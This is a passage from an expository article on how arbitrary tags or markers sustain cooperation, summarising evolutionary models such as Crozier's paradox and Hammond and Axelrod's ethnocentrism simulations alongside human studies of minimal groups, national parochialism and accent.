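Suppose, for example, that individuals spend half their meetings with their own type and half with someone drawn at random, that b = 3 and c = 1, and that everyone helps everyone. The average payoff is then 2. A rare newcomer with a different tag that helps only its own type still receives help in every meeting but gives it in only half, so it averages 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and spreads. If the population ends up split equally between two tags and everyone helps only their own type, help occurs in three quarters of meetings and the average payoff falls to 1.5, so in this case the population would have been better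 off without tags.

More tag diversity does not always favour players who help only those sharing their tag. Zhang, Hadzibeganovic and Han (2025), in *Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations*, simulated the snowdrift game, in which a player does best by doing the opposite of its partner. Some sites on their grid were permanently empty. When cooperating lowered a player's payoff only slightly and the empty sites were not too clustered, having more tags reduced same-tag-only cooperation but increased unconditional cooperation. The result may not carry over to the donation game, where defecting is always the better reply.

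### Crozier's paradox

In the models described so far, new tags come from mutation. Without mutation, favouring one's own tag may eliminate the diversity that makes tags useful. This problem is called Crozier's paradox, after the biologist Ross Crozier.

Suppose 90% of a population of birds are blue and 10% are orange, and all of them help only birds of their own colour. With b = 3 and c = 1, a blue bird averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and an orange bird only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Blue therefore spreads until every bird is blue. Colour then no longer distinguishes kin from anyone else, and a blue bird that helps nobody can exploit the rest.

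Biologists have usually proposed that tags stay diverse for reasons unrelated to helping. For example, rare versions of the MHC immune genes may protect their carriers against parasites. If animals also recognise kin by these genes, parasites could preserve the diversity that recognition needs.

Scott, Grafen and West (2022), in *Multiple social encounters can eliminate Crozier’s paradox and stabilise genetic kin recognition*, argue that outside help may be unnecessary. Earlier models assumed that an individual loses its chance to help if the first partner it meets has the wrong tag. In theirs, it looks for another partner with probability α and gives up otherwise. If a fraction p of its group has the same tag, it finds a match with probability p/(1 − α(1 − p)), which gives the following figures:

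| Probability of searching again (α) | Match found with a tag at 90% | Match found with a tag at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 90% | 10% |
| **0.9** | 99% | 53% |
| **0.99** | almost 100% | 92% |
| **1** | 100% | 100% |

Persistent searching therefore removes most of the disadvantage of a rare tag. Rare tags are also better evidence of kinship. Suppose a quarter of an individual's encounters are with others who share its tag by recent common descent, and any match in the remaining encounters is a coincidence. If 1% of the population carries the tag, about 97% of matches are with kin, compared with only 27% if 90% of the population carries it.

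In the model of Scott and colleagues, cheating helps keep tags diverse. Defectors do best among bearers of common tags, whose help often goes to non-relatives. Helpers come to make up a larger share of the bearers of rare tags, and those tags spread until they lose this advantage. Crozier's original argument left out defectors, and therefore this effect.

They did not allow tags to mutate, so only selection could preserve diversity. When searching was free and unlimited, tags stayed diverse wherever kin selection favoured helping those with the same tag. That required

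R_tag × b − c − (b − c) × R_comp > 0,

where R_tag is relatedness to partners with the same tag and R_comp is relatedness to the individuals that the extra offspring displace. If b is three times c and R_comp is 0.1, R_tag must be above 0.4, rather than the one third that Hamilton's rule requires without such competition.

Recognition was stable under fewer conditions when searching reduced fitness or individuals soon gave up the search. The explanation is therefore more convincing for birds and mammals that can choose whom to help than for bacteria, which have less control over their neighbours.

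### Cooperation in phenotype space

Real traits often change in small steps, so *Evolution of Cooperation by phenotypic similarity* (Antal, Ohtsuki and colleagues, 2008) uses whole numbers as tags in a well-mixed population. An offspring's number is one higher than its parent's with probability v, one lower with the same probability, and otherwise the same. Separately, with probability u, the offspring adopts a random behaviour. Cooperators help only those with their own number.

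The population drifts along the number line as a cluster, which sometimes splits, though usually only one part survives. Two individuals with the same number tend to have a recent common ancestor, so there has been less time for their behaviours to diverge. To measure how much this helps cooperators, Antal and colleagues used three probabilities:

- z: two individuals have the same number;
- g: two individuals have the same number and the same behaviour;
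- h: two individuals have the same number, and one of them has the same behaviour as a third individual chosen at random.

Cooperators are more common than defectors on average if

bg − cz > (b − c)h.

A cooperator pays c whenever numbers match but receives b only if the partner also cooperates. The right-hand side is the comparison with the population average. Because selection is weak, Antal and colleagues could calculate these probabilities as if payoffs had no effect on reproduction, by tracing individuals back to their common ancestors. For a large population of size N, with small Nu and large Nv, they found

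- z = 1/√(8Nv);
- g = z(1 − Nu/2);
- h = z[1 − Nu(2 + √3)/4].

Putting these into the inequality cancels both mutation rates and leaves b/c > 1 + 2/√3, or about 2.15.

If Nu is 0.1, for example, two individuals with the same number share a behaviour 95% of the time, but either of them shares one with a random third individual 90.7% of the time. The relatedness of individuals with the same number is therefore (0.95 − 0.907)/(1 − 0.907), or about 0.46. By Hamilton's rule, b/c must exceed 1/0.46, which is the same threshold apart from rounding.

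With more traits, two individuals are less likely to match on all of them by chance. As the number of traits approaches infinity, the threshold falls toward 1 under the same assumptions about mutation.

### When recognition is imperfect

In *The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition*, Kroumi (2026) allowed cooperators to help others who do not match them exactly. Each individual has n traits, and the distance d between two individuals is the total number of steps between their traits. A cooperator always helps an exact match, and its probability of helping falls with distance as e^(−αd), where α here measures how sharply it discriminates.

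Kroumi proved that sharper discrimination and additional traits each always lower the required b/c. The table uses his formula for an infinite number of traits, with an average of one individual in the population adopting a random behaviour and three changing a trait in each generation.

| Discrimination (α) | Chance of helping at distance 1 | Chance of helping at distance 3 | Required b/c |
|---|---|---|---|
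| **0.1** | 90% | 74% | 7.4 |
| **0.5** | 61% | 22% | 2.5 |
| **1** | 37% | 5% | 1.9 |
| **2** | 14% | 0.2% | 1.6 |
| **Exact matching only** | 0% | 0% | 1.55 |

Cooperators can thus make many mistakes before the threshold becomes very high. When α is 1, they help more than a third of those one step away, but the threshold is only about a fifth higher than with exact matching. When α is 0, they help everyone, and no benefit is large enough.

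Every cooperator in the model has the same α, so the model does not show whether sharp discrimination would evolve. The cooperators' mistakes are also limited to helping individuals who are visibly different. Sharper discrimination gives no protection against a defector whose traits exactly match a cooperator's.

### How fast tags must change

In these well-mixed models, cooperation does better when tags change often and behaviour changes rarely. The formula of Antal and colleagues for a single trait gives these thresholds when changes in behaviour are extremely rare:

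| Tag changes in the whole population per generation | Required b/c |
|---|---|
| **0.1** | 9.6 |
| **1** | 2.9 |
| **10** | 2.2 |
| **Very many** | 2.15 |

Most of the gain comes from raising the rate of tag changes to about one per generation. Frequent changes in behaviour undo this gain. Even with very many tag changes, the threshold rises to 2.6 if one individual adopts a random behaviour every two generations, and to about 11 if 50 do so every generation. Kroumi found that with two or more traits and fast enough tag changes, the threshold approaches 1 no matter how often behaviour changes.

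Traulsen and Nowak's condition requires v/u to exceed 2/(b/c − 1). If b is three times c, mutations that change tag and behaviour together must be more common than those that change behaviour alone. If b is only 1.5 times c, they must be more than four times as common.

Traulsen and Nowak's conclusion that one gene must control both tag and behaviour seems to conflict with the model of Antal and colleagues, where the two mutate independently. The models differ in how many tags exist at once. Traulsen and Nowak assume that mutations are so rare that everyone usually has the same tag and behaviour, so a population of red defectors needs a double mutation to produce a blue cooperator. In Antal and colleagues' model, tags change so often that many are always present, and a cooperator can change its tag without changing its behaviour.

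In Traulsen and Nowak's simulations, increasing all kinds of mutation together raised the b/c required for cooperation. If every tag always has some defectors, cooperators have no safe tag to move to. The same happens in very large populations, where defectors with a particular tag take a long time to die out.

Antal and colleagues suggest that people may meet the condition because they can change their superficial appearance more easily than their basic behaviour. But defectors can change their appearance too. In these models, a defector gets a new tag only by random mutation or by copying someone who already has it. A defector that deliberately looked for the tag cooperators were using could acquire it much sooner.

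## How favouring one's own group evolves in simulations

In well-mixed populations with only a few tags, cooperators struggle to find a new tag before defectors take over the old one. Hammond and Axelrod (2006), in *Evolution of contingent altruism when cooperation is expensive*, found that four tags can be enough to sustain cooperation if agents interact and reproduce locally. Their agents could help those with the same tag, those with other tags, both or neither, and most ended up helping only those with the same tag. Modellers call this the ethnocentric strategy, after the human tendency to favour one's own ethnic group.

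### Four tags on a grid

The agents live on a grid of 50 by 50 sites, whose edges join up so that every site has four neighbours. Each agent has one of four colours as its tag, one rule for meeting its own colour and another for meeting other colours. The two rules combine into four strategies:

- **ethnocentric** agents help only their own colour;
- **universal helpers** help everyone;
- **selfish** agents help nobody;
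- **traitorous** agents help only other colours.

The grid starts empty, and each period has four steps:

1. One new agent, with a random colour and random rules, arrives at an empty site.
2. Every agent starts with a 12% chance of reproducing and meets each of its neighbours once. Helping a neighbour lowers the helper's chance by 1 percentage point and raises the neighbour's by 3.
3. In random order, agents get their chance to reproduce. An offspring needs an empty site next to its parent. It inherits the parent's colour and rules, but each of these three traits has a 0.5% chance of mutating.
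4. Each agent has a 10% chance of dying.

Hammond and Axelrod ran the model ten times for 2,000 periods each and averaged the results over the last 100 periods. About 76% of agents were ethnocentric, 13% were universal helpers, 9% were selfish and 2% were traitorous. Agents gave help 74% of the time when they could have.

Colour and strategy mutate separately, so falsebeards can arise. A blue ethnocentric agent with four neighbours like itself has a 12 + 4 × 2 = 20% chance of reproducing. A selfish blue agent there has a 24% chance, so selfish blues spread through the cluster. Once their neighbours are selfish too, their chance falls back to 12%. Red ethnocentric agents in the next cluster still help each other, and their offspring fill most of the empty sites between the clusters. Cooperation survives because other groups replace those taken over by selfish agents. This also happens in the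 tag cycles of well-mixed populations, but here the replacements are already nearby.

Hammond and Axelrod also ran the model without the grid, the tags or both to find out how much each contributed. In the table, "helpers" are ethnocentric agents and universal helpers combined.

| Version | Helpers | Help given |
|---|---|---|
| **Random meetings, no tags** | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| **Random meetings, four tags** | 22.0% | 14.5% |
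| **Grid, no tags** | 74.4% | 75.3% |
| **Grid, four tags** | 89.0% | 74.2% |
| **Grid, no tags, cost doubled** | 13.7% | 14.0% |
| **Grid, four tags, cost doubled** | 68.0% | 56.1% |
| **Grid, no tags, half of meetings random** | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| **Grid, four tags, half of meetings random** | 78.4% | 57.5% |

The result with both grid and tags held up well in other checks. Helpers still made up at least 83% of the population when Hammond and Axelrod halved or doubled the grid's width or the rate of immigration, mutation or death. They made up 87% with two colours instead of four, and 88% when agents misjudged whether colours matched in one meeting out of ten. They also took over a grid that started full of selfish agents.

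At the standard cost, tags increased the number of helpers but not the amount of help. About a fifth of meetings were between agents of different colours, and most agents refused to help in those. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* (Bausch, 2015) reports that cooperation is higher when the model has no groups, and argues that this breaks the supposed link between ethnocentrism and cooperation. But the doubled-cost runs show that tags can make a large difference when the cost of helping is high. The highest cost at which helpers still make up at least half the population is 47% of the benefit without tags and 78% with them.

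Kaznatcheev and Shultz (2011) concluded in *Ethnocentrism Maintains Cooperation, but Keeping One's Children Close Fuels It* that tags maintain cooperation but do not create it. In their simulations, cooperation rose about equally fast with and without tags for the first 300 periods, until the grid filled up. It then declined in the runs without tags but held steady in the runs with them. By the end, the gap was more than 40 percentage points when the recipient gained twice what the helper lost, but less than 10 when the recipient gained four times what the helper lost.

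### Exploiting helpers or holding back free riders

Ethnocentric agents and universal helpers both help their own colour, so any advantage of one over the other must come from meetings between colours. *Why Is Ethnocentrism More Common Than Humanitarianism?* (Shultz, Hartshorn and Kaznatcheev, 2009) tested two explanations. The "direct" hypothesis is that ethnocentric agents take help from universal helpers across the border between clusters and give none back. The "free-rider-suppression" hypothesis is that ethnocentric agents are better at holding back selfish and traitorous agents of other colours, which universal helpers keep helping.

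Both explanations look plausible on paper. Suppose an agent at the border has two neighbours of its own colour and strategy, one neighbour across the border, and an empty site beside it. Its chance of reproducing then depends on which strategies meet:

| Strategies at the border | First strategy | Second strategy |
|---|---|---|
| **Ethnocentric and universal helper** | 19% | 15% |
| **Ethnocentric and selfish** | 16% | 12% |
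| **Universal helper and selfish** | 15% | 15% |

Ethnocentric agents are four points ahead of either rival, while universal helpers only draw level with selfish agents.

Shultz and colleagues followed 50 populations for 1,000 periods. Universal helpers kept pace with ethnocentric agents at first, and in about half of the populations they had a long early lead. They began to fall behind around period 300, when populations levelled off at just under 1,600 agents and growing clusters ran into each other. Both hypotheses predict this timing, because both depend on contact between clusters.

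After period 300, the average numbers of ethnocentric agents and universal helpers had a correlation of −0.99. Adjusting for the number of selfish agents did not change this correlation, and adjusting for the number of traitorous agents weakened it only to −0.76. Shultz and colleagues took this as support for the direct hypothesis. The support is weak because the two strategies together make up about 90% of a population of nearly constant size, so one can hardly grow without the other shrinking.

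Removing strategies from the model is a better test. If ethnocentric agents win by suppressing free riders, universal helpers should do badly against free riders when ethnocentric agents are absent. Shultz and colleagues found that universal helpers did about as well against free riders as ethnocentric agents did. In a repeat of the experiment with only two strategies at a time, universal helpers outnumbered selfish agents by 1,517 to 143, and ethnocentric agents outnumbered selfish agents by 1,414 to 157.

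Selfish agents do worse than the border calculation suggests because they get no help from their own kind. Behind the border their chance of reproducing is 12%, barely above the death rate, so their clusters fill gaps slowly. Populations of selfish agents alone averaged 659 agents, compared with 1,707 for universal helpers alone. Traitorous agents also refuse to help their own colour, and they lose fitness by helping ethnocentric agents of other colours, which don't help them in return. This probably explains why traitorous agents usually come last.

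The removal experiments support the direct hypothesis, but Kaznatcheev and Shultz later revised it after noticing that cooperation also declined on crowded grids without tags, where no ethnocentric agents could have caused the decline. In their revised version, universal helpers decline because they cannot avoid being exploited on a crowded grid, while ethnocentric agents keep up their numbers by exploiting the helpers.

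Free riders may matter more when helping has a higher cost. On the grid without tags, where all helpers are universal helpers, doubling that cost cut their share from 74% to 14%. But the evidence is mixed. When the removal experiments used a benefit of only 1.5 times the cost, selfish agents did better than before but still did not dominate universal helpers.

### Tags as evidence of kinship

Since offspring settle next to their parents, an agent's neighbours are often its relatives. *Altruism via Kin-Selection Strategies That Rely on Arbitrary Tags* (Axelrod, Hammond and Grafen, 2004) measured how far kinship explains the result. It used a similar model with a constant population of 2,000, in which offspring settled as close to their parents as possible. About 77% of agents became ethnocentric, and 91% of acts were cooperative.

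They extended Hamilton's rule to cover two helping traits at once, with a separate relatedness for each. Selection can act on one trait through its association with the other, but this indirect effect was negligible, so the rule reduces to two conditions. Selection favours helping one's own colour if relatedness between neighbours of the same colour is above c/b, which is one third here. It favours helping other colours if relatedness between neighbours of different colours is above the same threshold.

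After 25 generations, relatedness was 0.63 between neighbours of the same colour and close to zero between neighbours of different colours. Selection therefore strongly favoured the ethnocentric strategy. By generation 2,000, relatedness between same-colour neighbours had fallen to 0.33. Axelrod and colleagues explain that as clusters grow, more offspring have to settle far from their parents, so neighbours become less closely related. The decline stops at about one third, where selection no longer favours or opposes helping one's own colour.

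The model is therefore an example of phenotype matching, in which resemblance matters because it indicates kinship. Axelrod and colleagues also describe it this way, but they call the tags weak and potentially deceptive indicators of relatedness. In the 2006 model, however, the tags are quite accurate. About 89% of same-colour neighbours descend from the same immigrant, and 95% of neighbours with a common ancestor have the same colour. So an ethnocentric agent can refuse most strangers but rarely refuse a relative.

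This is a serious objection to using the model to explain ethnocentrism in people, who often favour members of their group whom they have never met and are not related to. Further experiments with the model strengthen it:

- When some agents could recognise common descent directly, those that helped only kin made up 76% of the population, and ethnocentric agents only 16%.
- When 30% of offspring changed colour, so that colour was a poorer guide to descent, universal helpers overtook ethnocentric agents.
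- When each agent had 16 neighbours instead of four, selfish agents were as common as ethnocentric ones.

The clearest test is to place offspring at random, so that neighbours are no more likely to be relatives than anyone else. When Axelrod and colleagues did this, only 1.3% of agents were ethnocentric and 0.1% of acts were cooperative. They attribute the remaining cooperation to new mutations that selection had not yet removed. Kaznatcheev and Shultz also placed offspring at random, and cooperation did not emerge, whether or not agents had tags.

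Tags could still increase cooperation beyond the effect of kinship alone. In the 2004 model, cooperation fell from 91% to 15.6% when all the agents looked alike, even though offspring still settled near their parents. But in the 2006 model, removing the tags did not reduce cooperation at the standard cost. The results probably differ because offspring in the 2004 model could settle farther away when there was no room beside their parents, which made location a poorer guide to kinship and colour a more useful one.

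### Altruism and war

An ethnocentric agent on the grid withholds help from agents of other colours but does not attack them. In Gardner and West's terms, this is facultative helping rather than harming. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, modelled hostility towards outsiders, or parochialism. They asked whether it could have evolved together with altruism within a group, even if neither could have evolved alone.

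The agents live in small groups and inherit two traits. An agent is either altruistic or not, and either parochial or tolerant. Altruists help their group at some loss to themselves. Tolerant agents gain from peaceful dealings with other groups, such as trade, while parochial agents miss out on these gains and make hostile encounters more likely. Only agents that are both parochial and altruistic fight. A group with more fighters is more likely to win a war, and the winners' offspring take over territory from the losers.

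Within a group, each trait is a disadvantage. A tolerant altruist gives up some of its own payoff to provide benefits that others share without contributing, and a parochial agent that doesn't fight still misses out on the gains from trade. Fighters have both disadvantages and may also die in battle, but war can more than make up for this. Suppose fighters make up 12 of the 20 members of one group and 4 of the 20 members of another, and that being a fighter reduces reproduction by a tenth. Without war, the fighters' share of the two groups together falls from 40% to 38% in one generation. If the first group conquers the second and its offspring fill both territories, the share rises to 57%.

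In the simulations, populations spent most of their time in one of two regimes. In one, most agents were tolerant and not altruistic, and wars were rare. In the other, parochial altruists and wars were both common. Each regime tends to sustain itself. When there are few fighters, wars are too rare for them to gain an advantage. Having many fighters leads to frequent wars, which allow groups with fighters to replace groups without them.

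Help for one's own group therefore has a different basis in the war model than in the grid models. Choi and Bowles's fighters depend on harming outsiders, whereas Hammond and Axelrod's ethnocentric agents prosper without harming anyone directly. The war model also doesn't show how a marker could survive faking, because group membership depends on where an agent lives and an outsider gains nothing by imitating a badge or an accent.

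The war model works only if conflict between ancestral groups was frequent and deadly enough to outweigh the fighters' losses within their own groups. In *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?* (2009), Bowles argued that it was. He estimated from archaeological remains and records of recent hunter-gatherers that warfare caused about 14% of deaths on average.

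Fry and Söderberg (2013), in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands and Implications for the Origins of War*, dispute this picture. They examined 148 killings in 21 societies of mobile foragers, whose way of life they consider closest to that of most human ancestors. More than half of the killings had a single killer, and most arose from personal disputes, family feuds, executions within the group or accidents rather than from fighting between communities. If ancestral killings were similar, war may have been too rare to sustain the parochial regime. But many of these societies were already influenced by colonial governments, which may have suppressed warfare, so they are an uncertain guide to how often groups fought tens of thousands of years ago.

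## Arbitrary group markers in human behaviour

People can favour their own group without a history of conflict. The social psychologist Henri Tajfel reported in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (1970) that merely dividing people into groups seemed to be enough to produce this favouritism. His groups, which psychologists now call minimal groups, had no past and no common purpose. Their labels were as arbitrary as the tags in the simulations of ethnocentrism, but the experimenter assigned them, so nobody could fake one.

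### Tajfel's schoolboys

The first experiment involved 64 boys aged 14 and 15 from the same house of a Bristol school, according to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*. The experimenters saw them eight at a time, asked them to estimate numbers of dots, and divided them into groups, supposedly based on their estimates. In the second experiment, the experimenters showed 48 boys slides of paintings by Klee and Kandinsky, then told them which painter they supposedly preferred. Neeson, in *Two Key Studies of Prejudice & Discrimination*, explains that the experimenters had in fact assigned them to groups at random.

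Each boy then sat alone in a cubicle and divided points between two others, knowing only their numbers and groups. The boys believed the points would determine their pay. Lumen Learning notes that they never gave points to themselves, so a boy could not directly earn anything by favouring his own group.

The boys had to choose from fixed pairs of rewards, arranged so that different aims led to different choices. Suppose, for example, that each extra point for a boy in the chooser's group comes with two extra points for a boy in the other group:

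| | Largest lead | Equal shares | Largest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Boy in own group** | 7 | 13 | 19 |
| **Boy in other group** | 1 | 13 | 25 |
| **Total** | 8 | 26 | 44 |

A boy chooses 19 and 25 if he wants to get as much money as possible out of the experimenters, or if he cares only about how much his own group gets. Choosing 7 and 1 makes sense only if he wants his group to be ahead, and it gives his group 12 fewer points.

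Tajfel, Billig and colleagues published the full results in 1971. In the second series of experiments, the joint total had no significant effect on the boys' choices. The amount their own group received did affect them, but the difference between the groups had the clearest effect, even when a bigger lead meant giving up other advantages.

Tajfel and colleagues discussed the results in terms of a general norm, common in some societies, about how to treat outsiders. Tajfel and Turner (1979) later cited the experiments as evidence that groups can discriminate without an open conflict, such as a contest one side has to lose. Their explanation, which became known as social identity theory, is that people take some of their self-respect from the groups they belong to and therefore want those groups to compare well with others. A preference for being ahead fits this theory. But the boys were dividing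 other people's money, so the experiments do not show that they would have helped their group at a cost to themselves.

### Help at a personal cost

*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined the results of experiments in which people had to give something up to help others. People cooperated more with members of their own group than with members of other groups, by d = 0.32 (the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation). If decisions follow a bell curve, a random decision about an ingroup member is more generous than a random decision about an outgroup member about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no favouritism.

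The average was 0.19 in situations such as dictator games, where one person divides money and the recipient has no say, and 0.42 in social dilemmas, where each person's payoff depends on the other's choice. Balliet and colleagues also found that people were more generous to their own group rather than especially harsh to others. Tajfel's boys look harsher, perhaps because their task made them compare the two groups directly.

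The larger effect in social dilemmas suggests that people expect something in return. The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi developed this explanation and sets it out in *The group heuristic*. In what he calls generalized exchange, someone who helps one person may get help in return from another. If people assume that such an exchange operates within their group, they have a reason to help members they will never meet again, because they might lose their place in it if they refuse.

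But this reason applies only if the other person knows that the two share a group. Experimenters in Japan varied what the partner knew. In one experiment, 78 people playing a Prisoner's Dilemma favoured their own group only when their partner also knew that they shared it. In another, 73 participants again showed no favouritism when they believed that their partner did not know their group. Social identity theory does not easily explain these results, because people's attachment to a group should not depend on what a partner knows.

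The combined results of Balliet and colleagues are consistent with this. Favouritism was stronger when both people knew each other's group than when only one did, and stronger when they chose at the same time than when one chose first. When one person chooses first, the other can respond directly to that choice, so there is less need to rely on group membership.

But expected favours probably do not explain all of the favouritism, because some remained in dictator games, where the recipient could not give anything back. Nakagawa, Yokota and Nakanishi (2015), in *The theoretical validity of Social Identity Theory and the Bounded Generalized Reciprocity*, also pointed out that most research on real groups had supported social identity theory, while support for the reciprocity account was still limited.

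Beliefs about what the partner knows matter for other labels too. In *Cooperation and Shared Beliefs about Trust in the Assurance Game*, Jansson and Eriksson (2015) told participants in a stag hunt that their partner had "high" or "low" trust in people. Even when the labels were arbitrary, they strongly predicted whether participants cooperated, as did what participants were told about the label their partner had seen for them. Players in a stag hunt do best by cooperating if they expect their partner to cooperate, so a meaningless label can become accurate because both players act on it.

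### Favouring one's own nation

Nations last much longer than minimal groups, which last an hour or so. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) reports an online Prisoner's Dilemma with 18,411 people. Each participant made 12 decisions with different partners. In each, they had 10 units to keep or give away, and every unit they gave was worth two to the partner, so b was twice c. The partner came from the same nation, another nation, or a nation the participant did not know.

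Participants gave more to partners from their own nation (d = 0.22). The difference was significant in 39 of the 42 nations, and the effect size ranged from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela. It was unrelated to the rule of law, religiosity or past exposure to disease, all of which researchers had expected to matter. Most participants played for hypothetical money, but some in Brazil, India and Poland played for real money, and this made no difference to the favouritism.

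For half of the decisions, participants knew that their choices would appear on a public website. If they favoured compatriots to build a reputation, they should have done so mainly in public. They gave a little more to everyone in public, but favoured compatriots equally in both conditions. This counts against reputation as the main motive, though the test was weak because the website identified participants only by a nickname of two letters and two numbers. Participants did expect more from compatriots, and these expectations correlated with their favouritism.

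It may be too early to call such favouritism universal. Romano and colleagues acknowledge that studies of less industrialised societies have found more variation. Ross and Pisor, in *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism*, conclude that parochial altruism is not found everywhere and depends on local conditions.

### How markers come to track norms

People who expect more from their own group will be disappointed if the marker does not predict how its bearers behave. McElreath, Boyd and Richerson (2003), in *Shared Norms and the Evolution of Ethnic Markers*, explain how an arbitrary marker could come to predict behaviour. They argue that dress and dialect help people find others who follow the same norms, for example about inheritance or raising children. They reject the common idea that ethnic markers evolved to direct altruism towards fellow members,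 because cheats could display the markers without helping.

Their model uses a coordination game with two behaviours, 1 and 0. Two people get 1 + δ each if they behave the same way and 1 each if they don't. Each person also has one of two visible markers and tends to interact with others who share it. People are more likely to copy the behaviour and marker of those who do well.

The marker first becomes informative when groups mix. Suppose 90% of one group have behaviour 1 and 90% have marker 1, but the two are unrelated within the group. In a neighbouring group, both figures are 10%. The table shows how many people with each marker have behaviour 1.

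| | Among people with marker 1 | Among people with marker 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **First group** | 90% | 90% |
| **Second group** | 10% | 10% |
| **Both groups, fully mixed** | 82% | 18% |

Within either group, the marker does not help predict behaviour, but after the groups mix, it predicts behaviour 82% of the time, because most people with marker 1 came from the group where behaviour 1 was common. People who choose partners with their own marker then coordinate more often and do better. Others copy the successful combinations of marker and behaviour, so the marker predicts behaviour even better.

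Too much migration works against this process by making the groups alike. The association between marker and behaviour also weakens when people copy the two from different people, which McElreath and colleagues call recombination, as in genetics. In their simulations, lasting differences in markers appeared only where there were lasting differences in behaviour, but the groups did not have to start with different markers. In one run, the same marker was initially more common in both groups, at 80% and 70%, but each group ended up with its own. The model also predicts that markers should differ most sharply at the borders between groups, where people most often meet others with different norms. McElreath and colleagues knew of some supporting evidence from Kenya but considered it inadequate.

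As in Robson's coordination game, faking a marker brings no benefit, because someone who displays marker 1 but has behaviour 0 attracts partners with behaviour 1 and loses δ each time.

McElreath and colleagues argue that punishment can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a coordination game. In a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, for example, a village might impose a fine of 2 on anyone who refuses to help. Among helpers, a refuser then gets 3 − 2 = 1, while a helper gets 3 − 1 = 2. Newcomers therefore do best by following the local norm, and markers can show them which norm applies. The fine, rather than the marker, sustains cooperation here. McElreath and colleagues leave the question of who bears the cost of punishing to other work.

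### Triangles and circles in the laboratory

Efferson, Lalive and Fehr (2008), in *The Coevolution of Cultural Groups and Ingroup Favoritism*, tested whether people would give meaning to an arbitrary marker. They divided each population of ten players in half, without telling the players which half they were in. Each player chose behaviour A or B. In one half, two players who both chose A got 41 points each, and two who both chose B got 21 each. In the other half, these payoffs were reversed. In both halves, two players who chose differently got 1 point each.

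The game lasted 80 periods, each with four stages:

1. Every player chose a behaviour and a shape, either a triangle or a circle.
2. One random player from each half secretly moved to the other.
3. Every player asked for either a partner with the same shape or a random partner, in both cases from their current half.
4. The pairs played the game and received their points.

In the second stage, players kept moving between the halves. A player who had just arrived from the half that favoured A would probably still choose A, and would do better to find someone else who did. Shapes could help with that search.

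In the final five periods, 87% of players asked for a partner with their own shape. In a control version, the computer reassigned the shapes at random after players had chosen them, and only about half asked for a matching partner. Players averaged 27.5 points per period in the main version and 20.8 in the control. At the start, shapes predicted behaviour no better in the main version than in the control, but by the end they predicted it much better.

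The players achieved this without knowing how common each combination was. They tended to keep or change their shape and behaviour together, especially after earning 41 points. This habit kept shape and behaviour associated, as genetic linkage does for a green beard and the behaviour that goes with it.

Asking for a matching partner was free, so some players might have done it just because they liked their own shape. Efferson and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which getting a matching partner cost 1 point. About 55–60% of players still asked for one in the later periods. The figure fell to 15–25% in two other versions. In one, A and B were worth the same in both halves, and everyone soon settled on A, so players' shapes could no longer indicate a difference in their choices. In the other, players had to keep their first shape for all 80 periods, even when they moved.

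In another laboratory experiment, people made a simple choice between two behaviours. In almost every session, the whole population converged on one behaviour and ignored the markers, an outcome similar to that of the version in which everyone settled on A. Markers therefore seem to become useful only when people have a lasting reason to behave differently from one another.

### Accent as a marker

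Players could change their shapes at will, which is safe as long as nobody gains by faking. The donation game needs a marker that is harder to acquire. *The evolution of tag-based cooperation in humans* (Cohen, 2012) considers whether accent could be reliable enough. Children pick up the accent around them without effort, but adults who move to a new region often keep their old one for life. *Affiliative terms and out-group perceptions* (Grueter and colleagues, 2021) describes accent as a reliable sign of group membership because it is hard to imitate and indicates that groups have long been apart. *The development of tag-based cooperation via a socially acquired trait* (Cohen and Haun, 2013) mentions another common argument for accent, which is that it is hard to hide.

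In the earlier inequality, s is low for accents because an outsider who imitates one in a brief encounter will usually fail, and k is high because learning to do it properly takes long exposure to local speech. An accent can therefore keep outsiders from exploiting the group. But a local who refuses to help still has a genuine accent, like a falsebeard that has inherited the marker without the helping behaviour, so the group needs another way to deter its own members.

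Accent influences people's preferences from an early age. In 2007 Katherine Kinzler, Emmanuel Dupoux and Elizabeth Spelke reported that ten-month-old infants preferred to take toys from someone who had spoken their native language, and that five-year-olds preferred friends with a native accent. Cohen, Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021) note in *Does accent trump skin color in guiding children's social preferences?* that both race and accent affect children's preferences, but that claims that accent matters more had lacked systematic comparisons between cultures. Taking a toy or choosing a friend requires no sacrifice from a child, so these preferences are only indirect evidence about cooperation.

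The evidence from adults fits the coordination theory better than the altruism theory. In one experiment, people used the accents of unfamiliar speakers to coordinate with them. The effect was strong for participants who lived in the speakers' city and weaker for those who lived farther away. But participants were no more generous or trusting towards local speakers than towards others.

People may be sensitive to accent without having evolved to use it as a tag. A comment published with Cohen's paper suggests that accent may have become useful only in larger societies, when people applied a general ability to track group markers to the information that accents happen to carry.

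### How the link can break

Like green-beard carriers, people can use a marker to decide how to treat a stranger, without any family tie or earlier dealings. In amoebae, a matched pair of neighbouring genes helps to keep the marker and the behaviour together, whereas in people the connection depends on learning and expectation, so it can change within a lifetime. Someone can keep an accent but stop helping, or move to another town and adopt its norms while still sounding foreign.

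People can also learn to attach different meanings to the same marker. In the Central African Republic, BaYaka foragers and Ngandu farmers live in the same villages and routinely exchange food despite their different beliefs. A marker that distinguishes the two groups could help a forager find a farmer to trade with, rather than lead the forager to favour other foragers.

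## What makes a marker hard to fake

An honest signal lets others correctly infer something they cannot see directly, such as whether its bearer will help them. It stays honest only if copying it is difficult or unprofitable for those who would mislead. Cronk, in *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena*, argues that hard-to-fake signals are useful when two broad groups have conflicting interests but particular individuals across them have interests in common. For example, a village may want to withhold help from outsiders in general, but if the villagers can recognise an outsider who would return their help, both he and the village gain.

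### The separating condition

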